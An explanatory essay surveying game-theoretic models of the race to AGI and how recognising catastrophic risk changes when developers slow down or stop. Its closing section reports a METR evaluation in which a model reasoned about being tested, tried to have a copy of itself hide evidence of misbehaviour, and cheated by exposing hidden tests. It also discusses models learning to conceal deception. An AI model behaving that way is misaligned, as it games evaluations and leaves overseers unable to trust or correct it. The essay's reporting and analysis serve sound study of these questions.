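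The size of the disaster does not affect the preemption threshold, but its probability does, because a failed launch wins no prize. If the players come to believe that the system has a 25% chance of being safe instead of 50%, the threshold rises from 2 to 4, which takes another year to reach at the same growth rate. Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would do little by itself to slow the race. He treats the accident as news about how bad a disaster would be. But developers could also learn from it that their systems fail more often than they thought, which by his formula would slow them a little.

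Safety research has the opposite effect. Raising the chance of success from 50% to 80% lowers the preemption threshold from 2 to 1.25, so deployment comes sooner, much as Dai feared. But in this case the system is actually safer, and when D is 10, the gap between the thresholds shrinks from 10 to 2.5.

The result also depends heavily on the winner taking nearly all the value. Tan expects this because the first AGI would give its owner economic and military dominance. If the runner-up could expect 40% of the value, the preemption threshold would be 10 instead of 2, and with an even split nobody would have a reason to hurry. Tan would like a treaty to share the winnings, or a regulator to require a deposit that developers lose if they deploy without a safety certificate. Either might work, but the delay would then come from a binding rule rather than from public awareness of the risk. He also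 admits that the ideal deposit, twice the cost of global ruin, is more than anyone could pay.

As evidence, he points out that the race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025, just as experts were warning about extinction. That fits his theory, but it fits equally well if leaders didn't believe the warnings or thought the systems they were deploying at the time were harmless.

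### The safer developer's reason to hurry

So far both players have been equally likely to build a safe system. Tan then lets one of them believe that its own system is safer than the rival's. With the winner taking everything, its advantage from going first becomes

L − F = π(self) × V − I + D × [π(self) − π(rival)]

The last term is what Tan calls the "saviour premium", the harm that the player expects to prevent by keeping a more dangerous rival from deploying. D is back in the calculation, but now it is a reason to deploy. The preemption threshold falls to

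{I − D × [π(self) − π(rival)]} ÷ π(self)

If the player gives its own system a 60% chance of being safe and the rival's 50%, the threshold is zero when D is 10. The player would then deploy a system with no commercial value and a 40% chance of disaster to keep the rival from deploying one that is slightly less safe. When D is 100, the threshold is −15, so the player would accept a considerable loss to go first. In this situation, recognizing the risk brings deployment forward, and the people who take the disaster most seriously have the strongest reason to deploy early.

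A developer who thinks the *rival* is safer has the opposite incentive. With the two probabilities swapped, the threshold is 4 when D is 10 and 22 when D is 100. Rivals can both believe they are the safer one, but at least one of them must be wrong. Tan attributes this belief to the heads of three AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who have all presented their own work as a safeguard against somebody else's. Their statements may be sincere or a convenient justification for something they wanted to do anyway, but the model gives the same result in both cases, provided that they act on the belief.

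### If the rival might also wait

Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds its fire survives as long as its enemy also holds fire. Waiting is then worth roughly zero instead of −(1 − π)D, and the threshold for a first strike is [I + (1 − π)D] ÷ π. This threshold rises with D and equals the survival threshold above when the winner takes everything. The bleak result for AI therefore comes entirely from his assumption about what happens to a player who waits.

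The cases in between are easy to work out, although Tan does not do so. Let m be the chance that the rival will deploy if this player holds back, and suppose nothing happens if neither deploys. With S = 0, the player deploys if

V > [I + (1 − m)(1 − π)D] ÷ π

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Threshold if D = 10 | Threshold if D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 3 | 12 |
| 50% | 7 | 52 |
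| 0% | 12 | 102 |

The disaster cancels completely only in the first row. If there is even a 10% chance that the rival will hold back too, and D is 100, the threshold is six times as high. So the larger the shared disaster, the more certain a player has to be about its rival before it can ignore the disaster. (In terms of Grace's inequality, 1 − m is q, the chance that one's own restraint changes the outcome, and Tan has set it to zero.)

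Tan's defence is that the race has already begun, so a rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". This fairly describes a competitor that has already spent the money and hired the staff, but that competitor faces the same payoffs and is presumably asking the same question. Tan shows that deploying is the best response to a rival who is certain to deploy, but not that the rival is certain to deploy. He also cites a 2002 model of research races by the economist Helen Weeds, in which competitors hold back together because each values waiting, though the losses in her model fall on the firm that fails.

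### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, treats the rival's speed as a choice. Two countries simultaneously decide whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. One of them is certain to succeed. The winner gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c.

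Accelerating alone increases a country's expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. If, for illustration, A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the increase is 2, and the kind of game depends on whether c is smaller or larger than 2.

If c is 1, these are the payoffs, with the first country's given first:

| | Second country: baseline | Second country: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **First country: baseline** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
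| **First country: accelerated** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and each gets 5, although each could have had 6.

If c is 4, the payoffs become:

| | Second country: baseline | Second country: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **First country: baseline** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **First country: accelerated** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

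Now a country that expects the other to keep to the baseline pace should do the same, because accelerating would reduce its payoff from 6 to 4. If it expects the other to accelerate, it should accelerate too. Both outcomes are stable because neither country can do better by changing course alone. This is a coordination game, and the first game can turn into it when the countries recognize a larger shared loss.

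The right-hand column of each table shows the situation Tan assumes. Once the second country has accelerated, the first gains 2 by following, whether c is 1, 4 or 4,000, because it suffers the loss either way. The left-hand column is different because neither country suffers the loss if both stay at the baseline pace. Abraham and colleagues therefore agree with Tan about how to respond to a rival who is certain to race, but they do not assume that certainty.

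In this example, a country should keep to the baseline pace if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is above 2 ÷ c, which is 50% when c is 4 and 10% when c is 20. Racing together remains stable even when countries recognise that the disaster would be worse, but each then needs less confidence in its rival before holding back.

The RAND model is probably too pessimistic because it assumes that both countries lose c whenever either accelerates, even if the careful country wins the race. If the danger came only from the first AGI built, a country that stayed at the baseline pace against an accelerating rival would have a one-in-four chance of preventing the loss. With the numbers above, restraint would then be the better choice whatever the other country did, provided c exceeded 8.

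Income earned before AGI arrives makes restraint harder to sustain. Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and countries earn income until it does. Suppose that accelerating alone earns an extra 0.5 per round, and that each country picks a pace and sticks to it. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a joint baseline pace is stable only if c exceeds 6.5, compared with 2 when there is no interim income. If the chance is 50%, the threshold is 2.5. The profits from moving fast are therefore a bigger obstacle to restraint when AGI is further away, because there are more rounds in which to collect them. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates, but only if it can tell when that has happened.

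The paper lists many simplifications, including the assumptions that AGI is certain to arrive and that both countries see the same risks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, starts from a gloomier position, in which the United States and China are locked into sabotaging each other. New weapons and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes make the rivalry worse. But in the final version of Root's model, adding the accumulated risk of a catastrophe could also create conditions for cooperation.

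### How likely must disaster be?

The RAND tables vary how bad the disaster is. An essay from August 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, varies how likely it is. Two sides choose whether to build superintelligence or pause. If neither builds, nothing changes. If one side builds a system that it can control, it takes something of value W from the other, so winning is as good as losing is bad. With probability p, the side that gets there first loses control and both suffer a harm H. A side whose rival is pausing should build only if (1 − p)W is greater than pH, which means

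p < W ÷ (W + H)

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is at 10%. With W = 10 and H = 90, one side's expected payoffs on either side of it are:

| What happens | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| This side builds, the other pauses | 5 | −10 |
| This side pauses, the other builds | −14 | −26 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |

In the 5% column, each side does better by building whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In the 20% column, each side does best to build if its rival builds and to pause if its rival pauses. This is a coordination game like the one above. The essay calls it a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

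The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a sceptic about AI risk, who had argued that nothing like nuclear deterrence could work unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%", because a side that held back might find that its rival had already won. With these payoffs, the crossover would reach 50% only if doom were no worse than winning is good. Ash's worry about losing does not affect the crossover, which applies when the rival pauses, because a side loses only when its rival builds. The worry does make it riskier to pause without being sure that the rival will too, which is a reason to want strong assurances.

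How people value the outcomes matters much more. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the break-even chance of doom is 10%, and the essay reports that Amodei and Musk have both put the chance at 10% or more. But one reader points out that an individual leader might also hope for a vastly longer life, which raises the break-even chance to 97% on Bostrom's figures.

A leader who reasons like that might not mind coming second, since a rival's cure for ageing would presumably work just as well. According to the essay, if a side gains more by winning than it loses by losing, there is a range of very low risks at which both sides prefer racing together to pausing together. They would then be racing because they wanted to, so trusting each other more would not make them stop.

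Another assumption is that only the winner's system matters, because the first superintelligence can stop any later one. In the comments, the author accepts that if a loser's misaligned system could also cause doom, pausing together could become the only stable outcome over a range of high risks. Holding back would then remove one source of danger, rather than leave the rival to create the same one.

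### Rivals who can change speed

Real companies can speed up and slow down as they watch each other, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can do this at any moment. In the model, a safety threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm's capabilities can rise at full speed. There is no danger while the leading firm's capabilities are below the threshold. Once they are above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the risk stays the same or rises as the leader moves further above the threshold.

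In the simplest case, the hazard rate is the same at any distance above the threshold. If safety advances at a fraction g of full development speed, and profits grow at a yearly rate G when both firms race, then keeping level with safety is better for both firms than racing forever when the hazard rate is above (1 − g) × G. For example, if profits grow by 10% a year and safety advances at 60% of full speed, the break-even hazard rate is 4% a year. Below that, the firms prefer the extra growth to the added safety, even though they know about the danger and nobody is forcing them to race.

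More generally, Fudenberg and Koh find three ranges of hazard, assuming that each firm responds only to the current state of the race. When the hazard is low, only racing is stable. When it is intermediate, both racing and a lasting joint slowdown are stable, as in the coordination game. When it is high, only the slowdown is stable. This is the opposite of Tan's conclusion, although the disaster still hits both competitors.

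When the danger depends on the firm in front, a pause by that firm reduces the risk until its pursuer catches up, even if the pursuer never slows down. In Tan's race, if one player holds back, another takes the same gamble. Real AI development probably has elements of both. A company with a clear lead can lower the danger by waiting, while one that is level with several reckless competitors mostly can't.

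Faster safety progress and more patient firms both favour pacing, but racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities.

### More than two companies

With more competitors, any one company's restraint matters less. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of doom but slows the firm. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry devotes less to safety and more to speed.

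They find that firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, but firms race anyway. Market size here seems to mean mainly the number of competing firms, judging by the university's page on the model (UChicago Harris, 2026). Dziuda explains there that firms keep racing because others are. Since a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, they might as well try to win. This is Tan's suicide region, but in this model it appears only when the market is large enough.

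Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it lowers the risk of doom if the number of firms is below the critical size and raises it if the number is above. Dziuda suggests that with few competitors, extra resources may allow a firm to pursue safety as well as speed. Limiting computing power could therefore make a market with few firms more dangerous.

If Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right, a company's behaviour is weak evidence of what its leaders believe. A leader could believe AGI is a bad bet, call publicly for regulation that would slow everyone down, and still race until the regulation arrived. This makes the objections to Dai's halt assumption more plausible, because even leaders who see the problem clearly would have a reason to continue.

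In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) adds three competing laboratories to his earlier model of pacing. At full speed, they take 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe, as in the earlier model. The shared danger doesn't cancel out completely here, because a laboratory that slows down removes its own third of the hazard, though the other two thirds remain.

He then asks how much a month's delay must reduce the risk before a laboratory will accept it. He measures the reduction as the fall in the hazard rate, added up over the whole period, if all three laboratories slowed down. Under a rule that binds everyone, a fall of 0.0025 is enough. If each laboratory decides alone but going fast doesn't help it win customers, the required fall triples to 0.0075, because each counts only its own third of the fall. Competition for the commercial prize raises the requirement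 to 0.083. Without the prize, the same three laboratories would take 55 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12%.

Gan does not calculate how much recognition alone delays the laboratories, but his model allows a rough estimate. If the laboratories saw no danger, they would put 95% of their computing power into making AI more capable, the model's maximum, and finish in 14.6 months. Knowing about the danger, they use 50% and take 18 months, so recognition delays them by a little over three months. A common rule that maximised the laboratories' own joint payoff would extend the period to 69 months.

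The three-month estimate should not be given much weight, because Gan chose the strength of the competition so that the laboratories would race at the speed he had assumed. If he had assumed that they use 25% of their computing power for capability research, his formula would give a delay of about seven and a half months. At 75%, the delay would be little more than one month. These figures are for reaching a level of capability, not for releasing a product, so a laboratory could still add a delay before release.

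Gan also tests what happens when one laboratory almost stops its capability research. Its two rivals cut their own research from 50% of computing power to 35%, whereas Tan would assume that they continue unchanged. By Gan's formula, this cut delays them by about two months. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, roughly a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves.

UChicago Harris reports that competitors should slow down when a rival credibly commits to going more carefully. In Gan's model, their response depends on the size of the commercial prize. When one of three laboratories slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory would keep without winning it. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up.

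## What changes when rivals can see that the others also know

The laboratories in Gan's second model respond when one of them slows down, which they can do only if they notice. Public awareness of a hazard doesn't guarantee that they will. A company may learn from it that the hazard is real, and perhaps that its rivals think so too, but not whether those rivals are training a larger model this month. This can be true even when the hazard is common knowledge, meaning that everyone recognises it, knows that the others do, knows that the others know this, and so on.

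In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks. If both men meant what they said, each knew about the danger and had heard the other acknowledge it, but neither had assurance about what the other would do.

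### When each firm can see the other stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm that stops keeps selling what it has already built. Using the technology carries no risk. A disaster can happen only while at least one firm is still developing it, at a hazard rate that depends solely on how advanced the leading firm is. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

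A firm deciding whether to continue compares the hazard rate with the percentage by which further development raises its profits. Because a disaster destroys all the firm's future profits, a hazard of 2% a year costs it about 2% of them. Development that raises profits by less than that isn't worth the risk.

If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, and it is common knowledge that both are rational, the leading firm's technology ends up between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it always believed its rival was about to stop.

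The upper limit holds because the firms can see each other. Suppose both are still developing when they reach it. If one stops, the other sees this and no longer has a reason to continue, since its rival isn't advancing and the hazard outweighs the extra profit. Each firm can work this out beforehand, so it can stop without fearing that the other will pull ahead. In Tan's race, where the disaster cancels out, a player who holds back can't influence the rival in this way.

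For example, suppose a firm's yearly profit is

(1 + own)^0.2 × (1 + rival)^(−0.1)

where "own" and "rival" are the years each firm has spent on development. After t years, another year of its own work raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.2 ÷ (1 + t). The rival's progress lowers profit by the same percentage whatever the firm does, so it drops out of this rate and the two limits coincide. If λ is the hazard rate that both firms believe in, they stop at

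t = 0.2 ÷ λ − 1

| Hazard both firms believe in | When the race stops |
|---|---|
| 0 | never |
| 0.5% a year | year 39 |
| 2% a year | year 9 |
| 4% a year | year 4 |
| 10% a year | year 1 |
| 20% a year or more | at once |

Recognition has a large effect here, even without a signed agreement. The effects discussed so far were delays, but in the 2% row, systems that would have needed ten years of development never arrive unless something changes the firms' minds.

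### What if only one firm is worried?

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard, but their model is easy to extend to firms that disagree, at least with the profits above. Suppose one firm believes the hazard is 10% a year, the other believes it is 2%, and each knows the other's view. The less worried firm will continue to year 9 whatever happens. The hazard depends only on the leader, so if the worried firm stopped in year 1, it would lose profits without reducing the hazard. It therefore also continues to year 9, and its better understanding of the danger causes no delay.

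A mistake about the rival's beliefs can do the same damage. Suppose both firms privately believe the hazard is 10%, but each is sure the other believes it is 2%. Each expects the other to continue to year 9, so both do. Each can watch the other perfectly, but sees exactly what it expected, so neither discovers its mistake. If the hazard really is 10%, the chance of disaster is 59%. If each had known what the other believed, both would have stopped after a year, and the chance would have been just under 10%.

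Public recognition could plausibly help most in this second case, because a frank conversation would be enough to end the race. But a firm that isn't worried also has a reason to say it is, since it gains if its rival stops. A firm may therefore want to see its rival act before believing it.

### Share, background risk and second thoughts

Competition for market share can make firms stop later. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard starts at 20% a year and grows at a rate of 40% a year. If the firms split the market evenly regardless of their technology, they stop after one year. If a one-year lead wins 73% of the market, the lower limit on the stopping time is 1.9 years and the upper limit is 3.5 years. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate for this case, both firms stop at the upper limit.

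The result is more sensitive to the nature of the danger. If a dangerous system remains dangerous after development ends, stopping only keeps the hazard from growing. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the firms should then compare the growth of profits with the yearly rise in the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard. A constant hazard therefore never stops this race, however severe it is.

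Worse news about the risk can even prolong development. Suppose profits are the same as in the first example, the discount rate is 5% a year, and the hazard rises by half a percentage point with each year of development. Under this rule, the firms stop after two and a quarter years if the hazard starts at 2% a year, but after six and a quarter if it starts at 10%, because firms that already face a high chance of ruin have less future profit to protect. This seems to me an unpleasant argument that it is too late to stop, but it follows from the assumptions. Those assumptions may fit a misaligned system that a company has already built and cannot reliably control better than they fit a hazard that vanishes when research stops.

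The upper limit also depends on firms being unable to restart. If they can restart, then when one firm stops, its rival might stop too and then quietly resume. Threats to resume could push the race past the limit or keep both firms well short of it. Fudenberg and Koh leave this for later work.

### When news of a stop travels slowly

Now suppose a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival finds out, and the danger continues in the meantime.

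Fudenberg and Koh's example uses a steady environment, in which a year of a firm's own development raises its profits at a rate of 50% and a year of its rival's lowers them at a rate of 25%. The hazard rate is 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within twelve months, and the discount rate is 10%. If each firm learned immediately when the other stopped, both would stop right away. Racing until disaster strikes can also be an equilibrium, but only if that news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. With a hazard rate of 0.6, the threshold would be seven years. It is hard to imagine a large AI company's stop going unnoticed for that long, so in this example slow news alone is not much of an obstacle to stopping.

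Faster news rules out endless racing, but the two firms may still stop later than they should. Each would prefer to stop second, because it would gain a little ground before following, so each may wait for the other. Faster news reduces that gain but not the danger of waiting, so it also shortens the wait.

Fudenberg and Koh prove a loose upper limit on the expected overshoot. With the numbers above, it applies only if news takes less than about 20 days on average. The limit is about five months if news takes a week and about two weeks if it takes a day.

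### When a rival might never stop

So far each firm has been certain that its rival would respond sensibly to a stop. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be a "crazy type", which never stops whatever it sees. A rational firm might also never stop. In their example, profits grow at 25% a year when both firms race, so a firm that puts the hazard at only 20% a year would keep racing. A firm's confidence that its rival is not a crazy type can therefore represent confidence that the rival recognises the hazard.

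Rational firms can coordinate in two ways. They can both stop at an agreed moment, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Which of these works depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational. The formulas in *Racing to Ruin* give these thresholds for the same numbers as before:

| Average time before news arrives | Below this chance, nobody ever stops | Above this chance, stopping first beats racing forever |
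|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 year | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 6 months | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 1 month | 5.2% | 5.2% |

(Fudenberg and Koh state that the discount rate must exceed the growth of profits when both firms race, and their own example breaks this condition. The payoffs remain finite, however, and the formulas still give thresholds.)

Under low trust, every equilibrium is a race until disaster. Under medium trust, which exists only in the first two rows, rational firms may both stop immediately or race forever, but neither will stop before the other. Under high trust, two rational firms become less likely to race forever as trust grows. For example, if news takes two years and each firm thinks the other has a 50% chance of being rational, the chance that two rational firms never stop is at most 4.4%.

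Somewhat faster monitoring can stop rivals from agreeing to halt, even when much faster monitoring would help them. Suppose two firms each give the other an 8% chance of being rational. If each takes four years to learn whether the other has stopped, they can agree to stop together, because a firm that broke the agreement to check on its rival would have to keep racing for years before it learned anything, which is too dangerous. If the delay is two years, the wait is short enough to risk. Both firms would rather keep racing until they have proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops and the agreement collapses. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls to about six months, because a rational rival will soon see the stop and follow.

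These thresholds are low mainly because the hazard is high. If the hazard rate is 0.6 instead of 1 and news takes two years, nobody stops unless each firm gives the other at least a 38% chance of being rational, compared with 8.7% before. Recognising a greater danger can make up for some lack of trust.

Shared awareness of the risk can't make up for a rival that actually never stops. The high-trust result applies to two rational firms, and a single crazy firm is enough to cause the disaster. If each firm independently has a 50% chance of being rational, at least one is crazy 75% of the time.

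### Keeping level with safety

A permanent stop is a lot to ask of a company. In the model from the last section, firms can change speed, and they are safe while they stay below a rising safety threshold. Fudenberg and Koh published this model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, after Amodei and other company heads called for pacing in September 2026.

The exact cutoffs depend on three numbers: α, the rate at which a firm's own development raises its profits; β, the rate at which its rival's development lowers them; and g, the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full development speed. The actual hazard may rise as the leader gets further ahead, so the "effective hazard" is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same amount. In the last column, α is 20% a year, β is 10% and g is 0.6.

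| Effective hazard | What is an equilibrium | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; firms level with safety cannot pace forever | Below 4% a year |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, inclusive | Racing and pacing | 4% to 8% a year |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing at all times | Above 8% a year |

The lower cutoff is the break-even point from the last section, since α − β is profit growth when both firms race. Below it, a firm that races can guarantee itself at least the profits of a joint race, whatever its rival does, so it has no reason to pace. Above the upper cutoff, even a firm whose rival always races would gain by slowing down for a while, because the safer interval is worth more than the lead the firm gives up.

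Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in the middle region where the leader is level with safety and a little ahead of its competitor. They vary what the leader expects the competitor to do, while keeping the danger and the firms' capabilities the same. If the leader expects the competitor to keep racing forever, it races too, because pacing until the competitor catches up would cost it about 1.5% of its expected profits. If it expects the competitor to draw level and then pace, it slows down at once.

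Under the pacing strategy, a leader slightly above the threshold may pause until safety catches up, or until its rival does. But if safety is far behind, the leader keeps racing because the wait would be long and dangerous. The pacing equilibrium may therefore produce no delay if firms recognise the hazard only once safety is already far behind.

The table applies to firms that respond only to the current state of the race. Firms can also respond to their rivals' past actions, for example by threatening to race forever if any firm breaks the pace. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, that threat sustains pacing whenever pacing is at least as profitable as racing, which gives the same lower cutoff. But to show that low hazards *force* a race among firms that respond to the past, Fudenberg and Koh also have to assume that the firms put little weight on the future. In the example, the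 discount rate and the effective hazard would have to add up to more than 50% a year.

### Models that rivals haven't seen

AI companies usually have unreleased models, and a rival may not know how good these are. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. Only deployed models earn profits, create danger or become visible to the rival. A firm can then race in secret for the length of the lag, and by the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead it will keep.

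In the middle region, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers in the table, a discount rate of 15% a year and a hazard that is constant above the threshold, their formula gives these limits:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 4.2% a year | 7 months |
| 4.5% a year | 17 months |
| 5% a year | 3.0 years |
| 6% a year | 7.0 years |
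| 8% a year or more | any length |

Near the lower cutoff, a few months of secrecy can determine whether firms pace or race. In this model, recognition of a greater hazard offsets secrecy, much as it offset distrust in the earlier model. But with any lag, both firms racing is also an equilibrium, even when the hazard is above the upper cutoff, though in a weaker sense of "equilibrium" than the one used for the three regions.

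Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a firm might benefit from committing to reveal its internal progress, perhaps by letting outside evaluators work inside the firm. If the commitment were not enforceable, rivals would have to judge whether the firm might later shut the evaluators out.

Both of these models have only two firms. The upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* also holds for more than two, because each firm that stops knows that the remaining ones will see it and stop in turn. Fudenberg and Koh do not extend the trust thresholds or the three regions of hazard to more firms. They also assume that firms care only about profits. Pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about harm to society, so this assumption may make the cutoffs too pessimistic. Assuming that both firms know the hazard probably makes them too optimistic, since the less worried firm can set the pace for both.

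### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

A company that publishes evidence of a dangerous capability also shows its rivals what it can build. Making a risk public may therefore reveal who is ahead, and several older models suggest that this information can make a race more dangerous.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI in which each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI avoids disaster with a probability equal to the team's safety level. The paper compares cases in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. In every case, they know how dangerous it is to cut safety.

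If every team knows every other team's capability, how careful the winning team is depends on the size of its lead. A team with a large lead can be careful and still win, while one with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. If capabilities are private, a team takes risks only when its own capability is low.

Armstrong and colleagues measure hostility as "enmity", which is how bad a rival's success would be as a fraction of how bad a disaster would be. They also vary the highest possible capability, which is measured against the cost of full safety. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

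| Enmity | Highest capability | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance of capabilities is safest in every row. Sharing information about capabilities raises the risk in the second and fourth rows but lowers it in the third. Armstrong and colleagues call the overall pattern "the curse of too much information". That phrase could mislead anyone who takes it as an argument against publicising dangers, because none of the columns shows teams that are unaware of the hazard.

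Their result also depends on the better-placed team always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect who wins. They call a race decisive when a small lead brings a large advantage. In their formula, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and 88% when it is 10.

When luck is taken into account, publishing capabilities is usually less dangerous than keeping them private. Some rivals learn that they are far apart and compete less, while others learn that they are close and cut corners. The second effect outweighs the first only when the race is highly decisive. The United States pressed ahead with the atomic bomb partly because it did not know how far Germany had got, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail.

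According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a race is likely to be decisive when the new technology extends an existing one, and less so when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. Making companies' relative positions public could be risky if they can reach AGI mainly by enlarging current systems, but it would probably help if they still need an unpredictable breakthrough. In the model, two countries both know the danger and can prefer a rival's success to disaster, so it is not limited to countries motivated only by profit.

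A close race can be less dangerous than an uneven one. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that can see each other's technical knowledge and decide in each period whether to deploy or wait. Waiting gives them a chance to learn how to deploy safely. If hostility is moderate, or the trailing state has little chance of winning, that state waits unless it catches up. If hostility is high and it has a reasonable chance of winning, it may gamble on an unsafe deployment. Under those conditions, the danger to both states falls if the trailing state catches up.

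In this model, knowledge of the hazard changes the decision to deploy, but in jumps. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can build if each such attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between roughly 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can wait. Above 20%, the leader can wait too, and if the other state catches up, both deploy a weaker version that they understand better. A safety improvement that lowers the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make both states deploy sooner and raise the overall chance of disaster. Stafford and colleagues chose the least dangerous equilibrium at each level of risk, so states that fail to coordinate on it might rush even when the risk is higher.

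## Why the size of an unsolved AI risk is hard to estimate

In Stafford and colleagues' example, lowering the risk of disaster from 21% to 16% could make both states deploy sooner. Nobody can measure the risk from advanced AI that precisely. Most models so far assume that the players know the risk, or at least have a definite estimate of it. In practice, developers have to guess, and informed people's guesses range from about 0.1% to 80%.

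### No record to count

Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of millions of past accidents, but no AI system has ever caused a global catastrophe, so there is no similar record to use. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n successes in a row with no failures, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ n. By that rule, a developer would need about 300 safe launches to show that the next one carries less than a 1% risk. The developer could include launches of weaker systems only if stronger systems were dangerous in the same way, and the main fear is that stronger systems will be dangerous in different ways.

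Tests before launch can substitute for evidence from real use if a model behaves the same way in both. But developers give models new tools and instructions after testing them, and customers use them in ways that nobody tested. A model may also be able to tell that it is being tested. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, saw OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also told METR that the model had tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

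It can be hard to know whether a fix has worked. Suppose a developer trains a model to stop deceiving people, and thinks there is a 70% chance that the training removed the tendency and a 30% chance that it taught the model to hide it. If the model would pass the developer's tests in both cases, the developer should still put the chance of hidden deception at 30% even after the model passes a hundred tests.

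METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI had caught it. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. METR considers this "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems. Leaders who wait to deploy AI until one of Dai's legible problems appears solved would face the same difficulty.

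### Eleven hours or two hundred and seventy

What a model can do should be easier to measure than what it might do unobserved. METR uses a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it used its trial submissions to expose hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The measurement depends on how METR scores these attempts:

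| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | far beyond the range METR trusts |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The lowest would put the model about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. It isn't obvious which way of scoring is right. A model that gets the answer from information its testers tried to hide hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it has shown an ability that may matter more to someone worried about losing control of AI.

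METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was probably sensible, but a trend is least useful for identifying a model that departs from it.

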